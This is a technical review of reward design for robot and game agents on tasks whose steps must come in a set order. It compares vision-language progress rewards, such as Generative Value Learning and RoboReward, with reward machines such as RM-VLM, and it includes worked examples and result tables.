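| Trained on collision questions | 41.9% | 42.9% | 27.6% |
| Trained on frame-order tasks | 42.9% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 16.2% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| Trained on collision questions | 35.2% | 22.9% | 24.8% |
| Trained on frame-order tasks | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |

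After training on collision questions, the 4B model did clearly better when it saw the frames in their true order. After training on frame-order tasks, its accuracy rose even more, but it did just as well with shuffled frames. The 8B model improved most when it received no frames, which suggests that it had learned about the questions or the answer format.

Across all the models and tests, 38 of the 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of true frame order included zero. But the typical interval was about ten points wide, so the study could easily have missed an advantage of a few points. Sadhu and Cooper also did not check which questions required knowing the frame order.

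Training on collisions alone made the 8B model much worse on real videos. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 44% on questions about time and from 85% to 12% on a task about the order of characters. Adding real videos to the training largely prevented the overall decline. A designer who trains a reward model on simulated events should therefore also test it on the agent's actual videos.

### What these errors mean for a reward

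None of these studies used the models' scores to train an agent, but an invented example shows how a modest error rate can make the wrong order pay. Suppose that, early in training, an agent that aims for the right sequence completes it in 10% of attempts, while one that aims for an easier but wrong sequence completes that in 80%. Suppose also that the reward model accepts 95% of right sequences and 30% of wrong ones, roughly the error rate of leading models on the reversed videos in the hard subset. With a reward of 1 for each accepted attempt and 0 otherwise, the average rewards are:

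- right sequence: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095
- wrong sequence: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

The right sequence would earn more once the agent had mastered it, but the agent may settle on the wrong one before then.

*Order Matters* (2026) tested vision-language models as judges of image sequences and found them more accurate near the start and end of a sequence than in the middle. Such a judge might therefore miss an agent's misplaced step more often in the middle of a long task.

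A designer can borrow the swapped captions of Bagad and colleagues to make a reward focus on order. Instead of the score for one description, the agent would receive the difference between two:

reward = score("rinse the cup, then shelve it") − score("shelve the cup, then rinse it")

Both descriptions mention the same objects and actions, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the credit a video gets for just showing a cup and a shelf. Subtraction can't make an order-blind model sensitive to order. With RoboCLIP's text encoder, for example, the difference would always be zero. The designer would also need a separate reward for doing the two tasks at all.

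Before training an agent, a designer can check whether the reward model uses the order of events by cutting videos of the actual task between subgoals and swapping the parts. Reversing the whole video is a weaker check because it also creates odd motion, such as water flowing up into a tap. A model could lower its score because of that motion and still ignore which subgoal came first.

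## Progress rewards: models trained or prompted to put frames in order

In a video of a robot completing a task, later frames usually show more of the task done. The order of the frames therefore provides a training signal without human ratings. If the video has T frames, frame t can get the label t/T. Many robot reward models since 2024 use this idea to produce a progress reward, which is based on a model's estimate of how much of the task is done. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey these methods in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* and note that they often assume later states are closer to completion.

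Putting frames in order is a different skill from judging whether events happened in the right order. A model may learn that a cup on the shelf appears late in successful videos and still give full reward to a robot that never rinsed the cup.

### Why Generative Value Learning shuffles the frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which needs no training. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, a task description and 30 frames from a video. The model wrote a completion percentage for each frame, with all the frames and its earlier answers in its context.

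When the frames came in their original order, the model tended to write steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did. GVL therefore shuffles the frames, so that the model has to rely on what each one shows. Only the first frame stays in place, as a reference point. Without that reference, the direction of many videos would be ambiguous, since opening a drawer looks like closing it in reverse.

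Shuffling also removes the order of events from the model's input, so apart from the first frame, GVL's percentages cannot depend on that order. Order matters only later, when a program puts the percentages back in sequence and compares them with time.

### Value-order correlation

Ma and colleagues call the result of this comparison value-order correlation (VOC). It is a rank correlation between the percentages and the true order of the frames. For n frames without ties, the standard formula is

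VOC = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's position in the video and its rank by percentage. The result is 1 if the percentages rise throughout and −1 if they fall throughout.

Suppose the model receives five frames in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 and outputs 0%, 40%, 20%, 90% and 60%. The upper half of the table lists these hypothetical values in frame order. The lower half shows an attempt in which the robot twice lifts a cup and drops it.

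| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Successful attempt* | | | | | |
| Percentage | 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| d² | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Attempt with two drops* | | | | | |
| Percentage | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Rank | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| d² | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The first attempt has a VOC of 1 − 6 × 2/120 = 0.9, and the second has 1 − 6 × 10/120 = 0.5. VOC depends only on the ranking of the percentages, so 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give a perfect VOC even though they would mean the task had barely begun.

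On RT-1, a collection of robot demonstrations, GVL's average VOC was 0.74. Rating each frame separately gave −0.08, so the model needed the other frames for comparison. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, its median VOC was 0.12, which rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one worked example of the same task.

VOC can also separate successes from failures. Ma and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if its VOC exceeded 0.5. This rule was correct for 71% of attempts on six simulated tasks. When they asked the model directly whether the robot had succeeded, its answers were correct for 62%. Without shuffling, successes and failures had nearly the same VOC.

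They then used GVL to choose which demonstrated actions a robot should imitate most closely. This helped on four of seven real tasks and hurt on two, with ten trials per task. The two that got worse had the lowest VOC, and the camera did not show progress clearly in them. The researchers note that VOC suits tasks whose frames have a unique order, which excludes repetitive tasks such as stirring and wiping.

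### Video-Language Critic: a penalty for falling scores

In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) train a model on frames kept in order. They started from CLIP4Clip but argue that averaging the frames is not enough for a reward, because reversing a video should usually change its score. They therefore use a transformer with position codes. It takes the frames and the task description and outputs a score S(t) for the video up to frame t.

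Training combines the usual contrastive loss with a ranking loss, which penalises any fall in the score during a successful video:

ranking loss = α × sum of max(S(t) − S(t+1), 0)

If the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, only the fall from 0.5 to 0.4 counts, and the loss is 0.1α. A score that just rose with the length of the video would have no ranking loss, so the contrastive part has to connect the score to the task.

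The ranking loss raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4% on a test where the model picked the successful attempt from several with the same starting scene. The test had only 19 scenes, so the gain is one or two scenes.

In reinforcement learning, the agents received this score plus a much larger reward for success. Alakuijala and colleagues compared success rates on 25 MetaWorld tasks after as many training steps as the benchmark's hand-written reward needs. The average success rate was 78% with the critic and 58% with the success reward alone. On six tasks that the critic had not seen in training, the average was 72% with the critic, about 50% with a fine-tuned RoboCLIP, and 41% with the success reward alone.

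The researchers suggest that scoring the whole video could allow for tasks that depend on history, but their experiments do not test this. They generated examples of failure by replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. These examples teach the model to recognize fumbling, but they are unlikely to include a competent robot that does two steps in the wrong order.

### Rank-Then-Act: a reward for looking like progress

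GVL relies on a model's existing ability to order frames. *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis et al., 2026) trains that ability. Its vision-language model receives frames from an expert's video, shuffled except for the first, and ranks the rest by progress. The reward for training this model is the rank correlation between its answer and the true order.

The researchers then freeze the model and use it to reward an agent. Every 15 steps, the model ranks two different shuffles of the latest 15 frames, and the agent's reward is the average correlation between these rankings and the true order. The reward is high when the agent's recent frames are easy to put back in order.

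The table shows success rates in the Game Boy puzzle game Catrap and in the opening of a Kirby game for the Game Boy. Levels 4 and 6 of Catrap require the player to back out of dead ends. Rank2Reward is an earlier method that also learns from the order of frames.

| Reward | Catrap, level 2 | Catrap, level 4 | Catrap, level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
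| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | – |
| GVL | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| CLIP on single images | 40% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| Success only | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |

Results on Catrap clearly improved when the model was trained to rank frames. But a version trained only on videos of MetaWorld's robot arm did at least as well, with 100%, 87% and 53% on the three levels. A model not trained on the puzzle is very unlikely to have learned its solution, so part of the reward probably comes from general signs of steady change. In MetaWorld, the model sometimes gave high scores to plausible movements that did not complete the task.

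Maksyuta and colleagues also tested the reward on videos that went forwards and backwards through the same stretch of a demonstration. With one-second windows, the total reward kept growing even though the agent made no net progress. Windows of three to five seconds mostly fixed this. With longer windows, the reward shrank towards zero.

The reward also covers only a short window, as MineCLIP does, so shelving a cup can look like steady progress whether or not the robot rinsed it in an earlier window.

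### What SOLE-R1 and RoboReward learned from failures

Two video reward models from 2026 receive frames in sequence and were trained on failures as well as successes. *SOLE-R1* updates its previous estimate of progress at every step. Some of its simulated training examples are demonstrations with random actions inserted, after which the robot either fails or recovers. The researchers could not rerun the robot for real videos, so they played short segments backwards to show progress being undone.

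Robots trained with SOLE-R1 as their only source of reward reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks. They reached that level on only seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini 3 Pro, often because they learned behavior that looked successful but didn't complete the task. Removing the random-action failures from SOLE-R1's training data made it more likely to reward such behavior too.

None of the 40 tasks has steps that the robot could complete in the wrong order. Most are single goals such as "Open the drawer". The few with two parts, such as turning a door handle and pulling the door open, can be completed in only one order.

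In the reversed segments, each frame keeps the progress label it had in the original video, whatever now comes before it. This teaches the model that progress can fall, but it also builds in the questionable assumption that a given frame always indicates the same amount of progress.

SOLE-R1's previous estimate gives it some memory, but that memory is a single number. If 50% can mean either "rinsed but not shelved" or "shelved but not rinsed", the model can't tell from the number which one happened. The model can also miss the event itself. In a review of failed attempts, the most common cause for SOLE-R1, at 34%, was a brief contact or a change that left little visible trace, such as a flipped switch.

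In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) instead give their model the video of the whole episode and have it output one score from 1 to 5. They created failure examples from successful videos by either changing the instruction, such as to "clean the pot" for a robot that put a pepper in it, or keeping the instruction and cutting the video short.

The larger of their two models had the lowest error of 22 models on their test, an average of 0.67 points on the five-point scale. When it gave the rewards for a real robot, success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards, the robot reached 75% and 90%.

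RoboReward is not trained on examples with reordered steps, and its scoring rules would not penalise them. A score of 5 means that the final state meets all the requirements, so a robot that shelves a cup, takes it down, rinses it and shelves it again would score the same as one that rinsed the cup before shelving it. Lee and colleagues leave multi-stage tasks to future work.

### When one frame reveals progress

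Labelling frames by time works for a single-frame model if every stage of the task looks different. Stages look different when each step makes a lasting change to the scene. In block stacking, for example, the height of the stack shows how many steps are done. The method fails when the task returns to an earlier scene or when a finished step leaves no visible trace.

In the cup task, whether a single frame shows progress depends on whether rinsing removes a visible stain. If the cup looks the same before and after, the same picture might be labelled 0% at the start and 50% after the rinse. A model trained to minimise squared error would predict 25% for both, and more data of this kind would not improve the prediction.

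The shelf causes a more serious error. In every successful video, the cup on the shelf comes at the end, so the model learns to give that picture about 100%. It has no example of an unrinsed cup on the shelf to suggest otherwise. Suppose it gives 0% to the start, 40% to rinsing, 70% to carrying the cup and 100% to the shelf:

| Attempt | Percentages in order | Last percentage | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
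| Rinse, carry, shelve | 0, 40, 70, 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Carry, shelve, then rinse | 0, 70, 100, 40 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Carry and shelve without rinsing | 0, 70, 100 | 100 | 1 |

Comparing the percentages with time reveals the wrong order but not the missing step, because the robot that skips the rinse still shows steady progress. A model that receives all the frames could in principle detect that none shows a rinse, but time labels from successful videos do little to train it to check.

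*ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how progress models handle such cases, using 24 robot tasks in which the current frame is not enough to judge progress. The tasks included inserting three tubes in a set order and pressing the same button eight times. Five models had average errors of 16 to 31 points out of 100. In the paper's examples, one estimate was far too high after the first tube, and a model gave nearly the same value to all eight button presses. Models with access to the entire history made these errors too.

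The errors fell to between 3 and 7 points when the researchers told the models which step was under way and placed each estimate at that step's true position in the task. Much of this improvement comes from the placement, since an estimate confined to one of six steps cannot be far off. When each step started from the model's own previous estimate, errors fell by 55% to 70% for three models, but by only 30% and 7% for the other two.

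Zhang and colleagues then had general vision-language models identify the current step and check when it was finished, while the progress model scored only that step. This reduced the error by 63% without retraining the progress model. The method is similar to changing the sentence given to CLIP partway through a task.

### Training on steps in the wrong order

A more direct remedy is to train the reward model on demonstrations in the wrong order. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of putting an object in a drawer, where closing an empty drawer produces an image much like success. They cut demonstrations into segments and swap two neighbouring ones, so that "open, place, close" becomes "open, close, place". They then label every frame from the first misplaced segment onwards as zero progress.

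The same closing frames now have a high label in one video and a label of zero in another. A single-frame model could only average the two labels, so RoboLongR has a memory that carries information through the whole episode. Some training videos also include a segment from another demonstration in place of the matching original, with the order of events unchanged. This discourages the model from treating any visible cut as a mistake.

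On 18 long simulated tasks, robots trained with this reward succeeded in 31.8% of attempts, 9.2 points more than with the best alternative. The lead was larger, at 37.8% to 23.6%, on nine tasks where later steps depend strongly on earlier ones. A larger lead on these tasks would be expected if training on order helped, but the method has other advantages. For example, it uses a separate signal of true success to lower the model's scores after repeated failures that the model had rated highly.

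The swapped videos are also imperfect imitations of real mistakes. The closing segment comes from a recording in which the object was already in the drawer, so the frames may show it there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the zero labels can also penalise a different order that is equally valid, or a robot that makes a mistake and then corrects it.

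## Reward machines: single-frame labels with a separate memory for order

In RoboLongR, one model has to both recognise events and remember them. A reward machine splits this work between an image model, which labels what is happening now, and a small program, which tracks which subgoals are done and gives the reward. The program's rules specify the required order, so a designer can read and check it.

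### A reward machine for the cup

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite-state machine that takes events in the environment as input. Its states include a starting state and usually some terminal states that end the episode. At each step, a labelling function identifies which events are true. In the simplest version, these events and the machine's current state determine its next state and the reward.

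For the cup task, the events could be "rinse", which is true while the cup is under running water, and "shelf", which is true while the cup stands on the shelf. The machine starts in the state "not rinsed" and follows these rules:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rinsed | rinse | Rinsed | 0 |
| Not rinsed | shelf | Failed (episode ends) | 0 |
| Rinsed | shelf | Done (episode ends) | 1 |
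| Either | anything else | no change | 0 |

The agent earns 1 for rinsing the cup and then shelving it. It earns 0 if it shelves the cup first, never rinses it, or never stops rinsing it. No score based only on single frames could reward the agent this way.

The "failed" state is optional. Without it, a robot that shelved the dirty cup could start over and still earn the full reward, as under ORCA's ordered coverage. A machine can also accept events in more than one order. For putting two cans in a basket, it would have separate states for "only the soup" and "only the sauce", both leading to "done".

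If the agent observes only the camera image, this reward is not Markov, since the same picture of a shelved cup earns a reward of 1 in one attempt and 0 in another. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore add the machine's state to the agent's state. The reward then depends only on the current step and this combined state, so it is Markov and standard learning algorithms apply. The agent also needs the machine's state to decide whether to take a clean-looking cup to the sink or the shelf.

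A reward of 1 at the very end may still be too rare to learn from. One remedy is to give each machine state a value based on the reward still available from it. If each transition discounts the future by 0.9, "rinsed" is worth 0.9, "not rinsed" is worth 0.81, and the terminal states are worth 0. At every step, the agent receives an extra reward:

extra reward = γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

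With γ = 0.99, rinsing the cup gives an immediate reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.081, and shelving it dirty gives −0.81. Extra rewards of this form do not change which policy is best.

The agent can also reuse its experience. If it carries an unrinsed cup to the shelf, the labels from that trip show what would have happened if the machine had been in "rinsed". Toro Icarte and colleagues also train the agent on that imagined version, so it learns how to reach the shelf even from a failed attempt.

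### Stating the order in temporal logic

A designer does not have to draw the machine. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, show how to translate several formal languages into reward machines, including linear temporal logic. This logic adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The cup goal could be:

eventually (rinse and eventually shelf)

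This formula allows the robot to shelve the dirty cup first, as long as it rinses and shelves it afterwards. A stricter version rules that out:

((not shelf) until rinse) and (eventually shelf)

Camacho and colleagues give the example of collecting wood and iron in any order and then using a factory. Another of their examples, "always not near a zombie", has to hold throughout. Translating a formula into a reward machine can, in the worst case, produce a machine enormously larger than the formula, but they note that existing tools work well in practice.

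*Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, a 2025 paper on learning event labels from recordings, notes that reward machines cover regular expressions and temporal logic over finite sequences. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that they do not cover temporal logic over infinite sequences. For example, no finite attempt can show whether a robot will keep returning to its charger forever. A reward machine can reward each return, but that is a different goal.

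### How RM-VLM gets its machine and labels

Reward machines long depended on hand-written labelling functions, which often read the simulator's internal state. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) train an image network to produce the labels, using only the known machine and the agent's rewards. However, several ways of labelling the images may fit the same rewards. In one of their tasks, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, a door and some lava in any order. Swapping the three names would not change any reward, so the network cannot learn from the rewards which name belongs to which item.

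In RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon's method, a pretrained language model receives the task sentence and a description of the environment. It lists the facts that matter, such as "the drawer is open", and writes a reward machine that uses them. A pretrained vision-language model then labels recorded images by answering one question per fact. Parac and Ardon used the open model Gemma-4-31B for both jobs in their experiments.

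The vision-language model receives many frames from an episode in order, rather than one image at a time, and labels each one. For objects the agent picks up, it identifies the frame in which the object disappears. A small network then learns to reproduce these labels from single images, or from two consecutive images for pickups, and supplies the labels when the agent is tested. The reward machine still stores the memory of earlier subgoals.

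The labels do not depend on the task, so Parac and Ardon could label one set of recordings and reuse it for every task in that environment, changing only the reward machine.

### A belief over machine states

Because the machine has memory, one wrong label can affect the rest of the episode. If the image model mistakes standing at the sink for rinsing, the machine moves to "rinsed" and stays there. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 frames is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

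RM-VLM therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each machine state. Suppose b(u) is the old belief in state u and the image model reports the labels L̃. The new belief in state u′ is proportional to

Σ_u b(u) × Σ_L P(L | u) × P(L̃ | L)

where the inner sum covers only the sets of true labels L that would move the machine from u to u′. P(L | u) is the probability that those labels are true when the machine is in state u. P(L̃ | L) is the probability that the image model would then report L̃, which depends on how often it misses events and how often it gives false alarms. Dividing by the total makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

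Parac and Ardon work through a step in an 8 × 8 grid world with six objects, where the task is to reach a red object. Each object has a colour and a shape, and the agent is equally likely to be in any of the 64 cells. The image model detects 90% of true facts and wrongly detects 5% of untrue ones.

Suppose it reports "red" but no shape. Either the agent is not on a red object and "red" is a false alarm, or it is on one of the two red objects and the model missed the shape:

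- not on red: about 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.037
- on red: 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.002

After normalization, the belief that the agent has not reached a red object is 0.94. A machine that treated the label as correct would have marked the task complete. If the model outputs "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the agent has reached a red object rises to 0.84.

The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward so far. With a reward of 1 for completing the task, "red" alone would earn about 0.06, and "red" with "circle" would earn 0.84. If later images make the completed state less likely, the agent loses some of that reward.

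### Results against rewards that judge the whole task

Parac and Ardon tested RM-VLM in the grid world, on a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube, and in a 3D room where the agent picks up balls and boxes. The agents learned from fixed sets of recorded attempts. Baselines included agents that only imitated the recordings and agents that used one of two other rewards from the same vision-language model. One reward used Generative Value Learning to estimate progress on the whole task. The other, success detection, asked the model for the first frame in which the whole task was complete.

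The table shows average success rates over five training runs. The last column uses the same machines with perfect labels.

| Task | Imitation | Progress estimates | Success detection | RM-VLM | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grid world* | | | | | |
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 22% | 31% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| All six objects, red before blue before green | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
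| Red, blue, then green object, avoiding triangles | 10% | 9% | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| *Robot arm* | | | | | |
| Open drawer and window | 60% | 63% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Close drawer and window, then lock both | 9% | 10% | 9% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 4% | 6% | 2% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 1% | 2% | 0% | 73% | 72% |
| *3D room* | | | | | |
| Red, green, then blue box | 15% | 21% | 20% | 74% | 75% |
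| All six objects, red before blue before green | 25% | 15% | 25% | 74% | 74% |
| Red, blue, then green ball, avoiding boxes | 16% | 18% | 18% | 56% | 58% |
| A ball, a box, then another ball | 37% | 38% | 44% | 93% | 93% |

These tasks test order much better than most robot benchmarks because the agent can physically visit the objects in the wrong order. Only eight of the 720 orders in which it could visit all six objects put red before blue and blue before green.

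The large gaps have more than one cause. RM-VLM leads by about 80 points even on putting the cube in the drawer, which is an end-state goal. Its reward machine includes intermediate steps such as unlocking the drawer, so RM-VLM can reward partial progress. Its agents also received the belief as an input, while the other agents in the grid world and the 3D room had to learn their own memory with a recurrent network. A stronger vision-language model might also judge whole tasks better than Gemma-4-31B did.

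The recordings from the grid world and the 3D room came from a scripted agent that mostly followed the tasks' reward machines, so they contained many useful examples. But in the grid world, agents that learned from scratch by trial and error did as well with RM-VLM's labels as with labels from the simulator.

### Memory explains much of the gap

In another grid-world experiment, Parac and Ardon examined why whole-task progress estimates did so poorly. They recorded 200 perfect attempts at "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" and computed the value-order correlation, which is 1 if the estimates rise throughout.

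| Method | Value-order correlation |
|---|---|
| Progress estimates from ordinary images | 0.54 |
| Same, with visited objects marked in yellow | 0.88 |
| Separate estimates before and after the triangle | 0.99 |

In an ordinary image, an agent crossing an empty cell looks the same whether or not it has visited the triangle. The yellow marking adds this information to the image, while splitting the attempt at the point where the agent reaches the triangle keeps it outside the image, as a reward machine does.

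Part of the increase to 0.99 may be automatic. If the two parts are equally long and every estimate in the second is higher than every estimate in the first, the correlation is about 0.75 even when the estimates within each part are random. The yellow marking doesn't raise the correlation in this way, so it is better evidence that memory was missing.

Splitting a task without adding memory made little difference. For "reach a red object or a triangle", which requires no memory, the correlation was 0.93 when one question covered the whole task and 0.94 when each goal had its own question.

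A separate memory is unnecessary when the image already shows the stage. Choi and colleagues tested their CLIP-based stages on a key-and-door puzzle, where picking up the key and opening the door both change the image. With 20 stages and two example images for each, agents solved the puzzle almost every time. The same method failed to teach a simulated humanoid to stand up, partly because irrelevant poses looked like real stages.

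*RMTL* (2026) describes a related problem in robot manipulation, where a sentence about the final goal gives an almost constant score for most of the attempt. *RMTL* therefore uses a separate sentence for each small step and trains the agent to switch between steps. A reward machine instead uses fixed rules to decide when a step is complete.

### How much labelling errors matter

The reward machine cannot correct a label that is consistently wrong. On the robot arm, RM-VLM closed and locked the drawer and window in 53% of episodes, compared with 97% with perfect labels. This was the only task that required recognising a closed drawer and a closed window. The vision-language model's labels were right in 75% of frames for "drawer open" and 59% for "window fully open". The window was fully open in only 36% of frames, so always answering "no" would have been right in 64%.

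The learning algorithm affected how much these errors hurt performance. With the same labels, Flow Q-Learning reached 92% on closing and locking but did worse than the original algorithm on the two tasks with the cube.

To measure the effect of errors more directly, Parac and Ardon randomly flipped correct labels in the grid world. They compared the full belief with naive tracking, which trusts every label, and with a simpler belief that ignores which facts can be true together. The results below are for visiting all six objects in the allowed order.

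| Labels flipped | Episodes where naive tracking goes wrong | Naive: success | Simple belief: success | Full belief: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 98% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

Even an image model that is right 98% of the time can therefore be too unreliable for a long sequence. A belief helps only if it is based on good information about the environment and the likely errors. Parac and Ardon estimated the error rates by comparing the image model's labels with correct ones for some of the recordings, so the method still needs some labelled data. When they assumed twice the true error rate at 5% noise, success fell to 0%.

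Real errors may also be harder to handle than random flips. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to gold being in a cell that holds only pyrite, and treats each dig there as independent evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, after three digs, even though the repeated digs provide no new information.

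RM-VLM's update also treats errors at different steps as independent. If a robot keeps holding a cup at an angle that resembles rinsing, the estimated probability that it has rinsed the cup could therefore keep rising, and RM-VLM would reward each increase. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training a model to predict the reward machine's state directly from the whole history. That model then has to infer the order of events itself, which the reward machine was supposed to make unnecessary.

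### Who writes the machine

The success rates above come from agents trained with reward machines, facts and label probabilities that experts wrote. Parac and Ardon tested the language model's versions separately. The model produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six were malformed, for example because two rules applied at once. A program can detect many such faults before training.

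The success depended on asking the language model for a separate machine for each independent part of the task. When it had to write one machine for the whole task, it failed in all ten attempts on each of three robot-arm tasks that could be completed in several orders. The prompts also described physical constraints in detail, such as the need to unlock a drawer before opening it, so the method still required some manual work.

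An agent can also learn the machine from experience. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) search for a simple machine that explains which attempts succeeded, giving less weight to attempts with uncertain labels. They search again whenever an attempt appears to contradict the current machine. Their agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than agents that relied on a recurrent network for memory.

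### What a finite machine can count

A reward machine can count up to any number fixed in advance. For "rinse the cup exactly three times, then shelve it", it needs one state each for zero, one, two and three rinses, plus the terminal states. It can also track some properties of a count with no upper limit, such as whether the number of rinses so far is even or odd, which takes only two states.

A reward machine cannot keep an exact count with no upper limit. For example, if the goal is "rinse any number of cups, then shelve exactly that many", a machine with ten states must have been in the same state at two different counts by the tenth rinse. It will treat those counts alike from then on, so it must give the wrong reward for at least one of them. A machine with more states has the same problem after more rinses.

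*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding counters. In one of its tasks, an agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each recipient and delivers everything. The machine with counters needs three states and two counters for any amount of mail, whereas an ordinary reward machine needs more states as the maximum amount grows. An ordinary machine can still handle attempts of limited length, because the count has a maximum, so in practice the obstacle is often the machine's size.

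Other extensions store different kinds of history. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list that the machine reads from the most recent entry backwards. The machine can then reward an agent for finding treasure in a maze and returning by the same route. The number of possible stacks can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, but in the maze the agent needs only the top entry to choose its next move. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks for delays and deadlines, such as letting the cup dry for ten minutes before shelving it.

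### What a label on one image cannot show

A reward machine can track the order of events only if its labels identify them. A still image does not show the direction, speed or smoothness of a movement, so movements that differ only in these properties get the same single-image label. If the task depends on the difference, no choice of states lets the machine detect it at that moment.

A reward machine can detect some movements from the labels of several frames. If the cup is labeled as on the table and later as on the shelf, the machine can detect that it went up, and a clock can give its average speed. The labels and the clock don't show whether the robot jerked the cup on the way or carried it steadily.

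Labels can also use more information than a single image contains. Camacho and colleagues let them depend on the previous state and the last action as well, so they can describe movements. The pickup detector in RM-VLM similarly uses two consecutive images. For "pour slowly, then stir gently", a designer could use a video model to label each short movement and a reward machine to check that the pouring came first.
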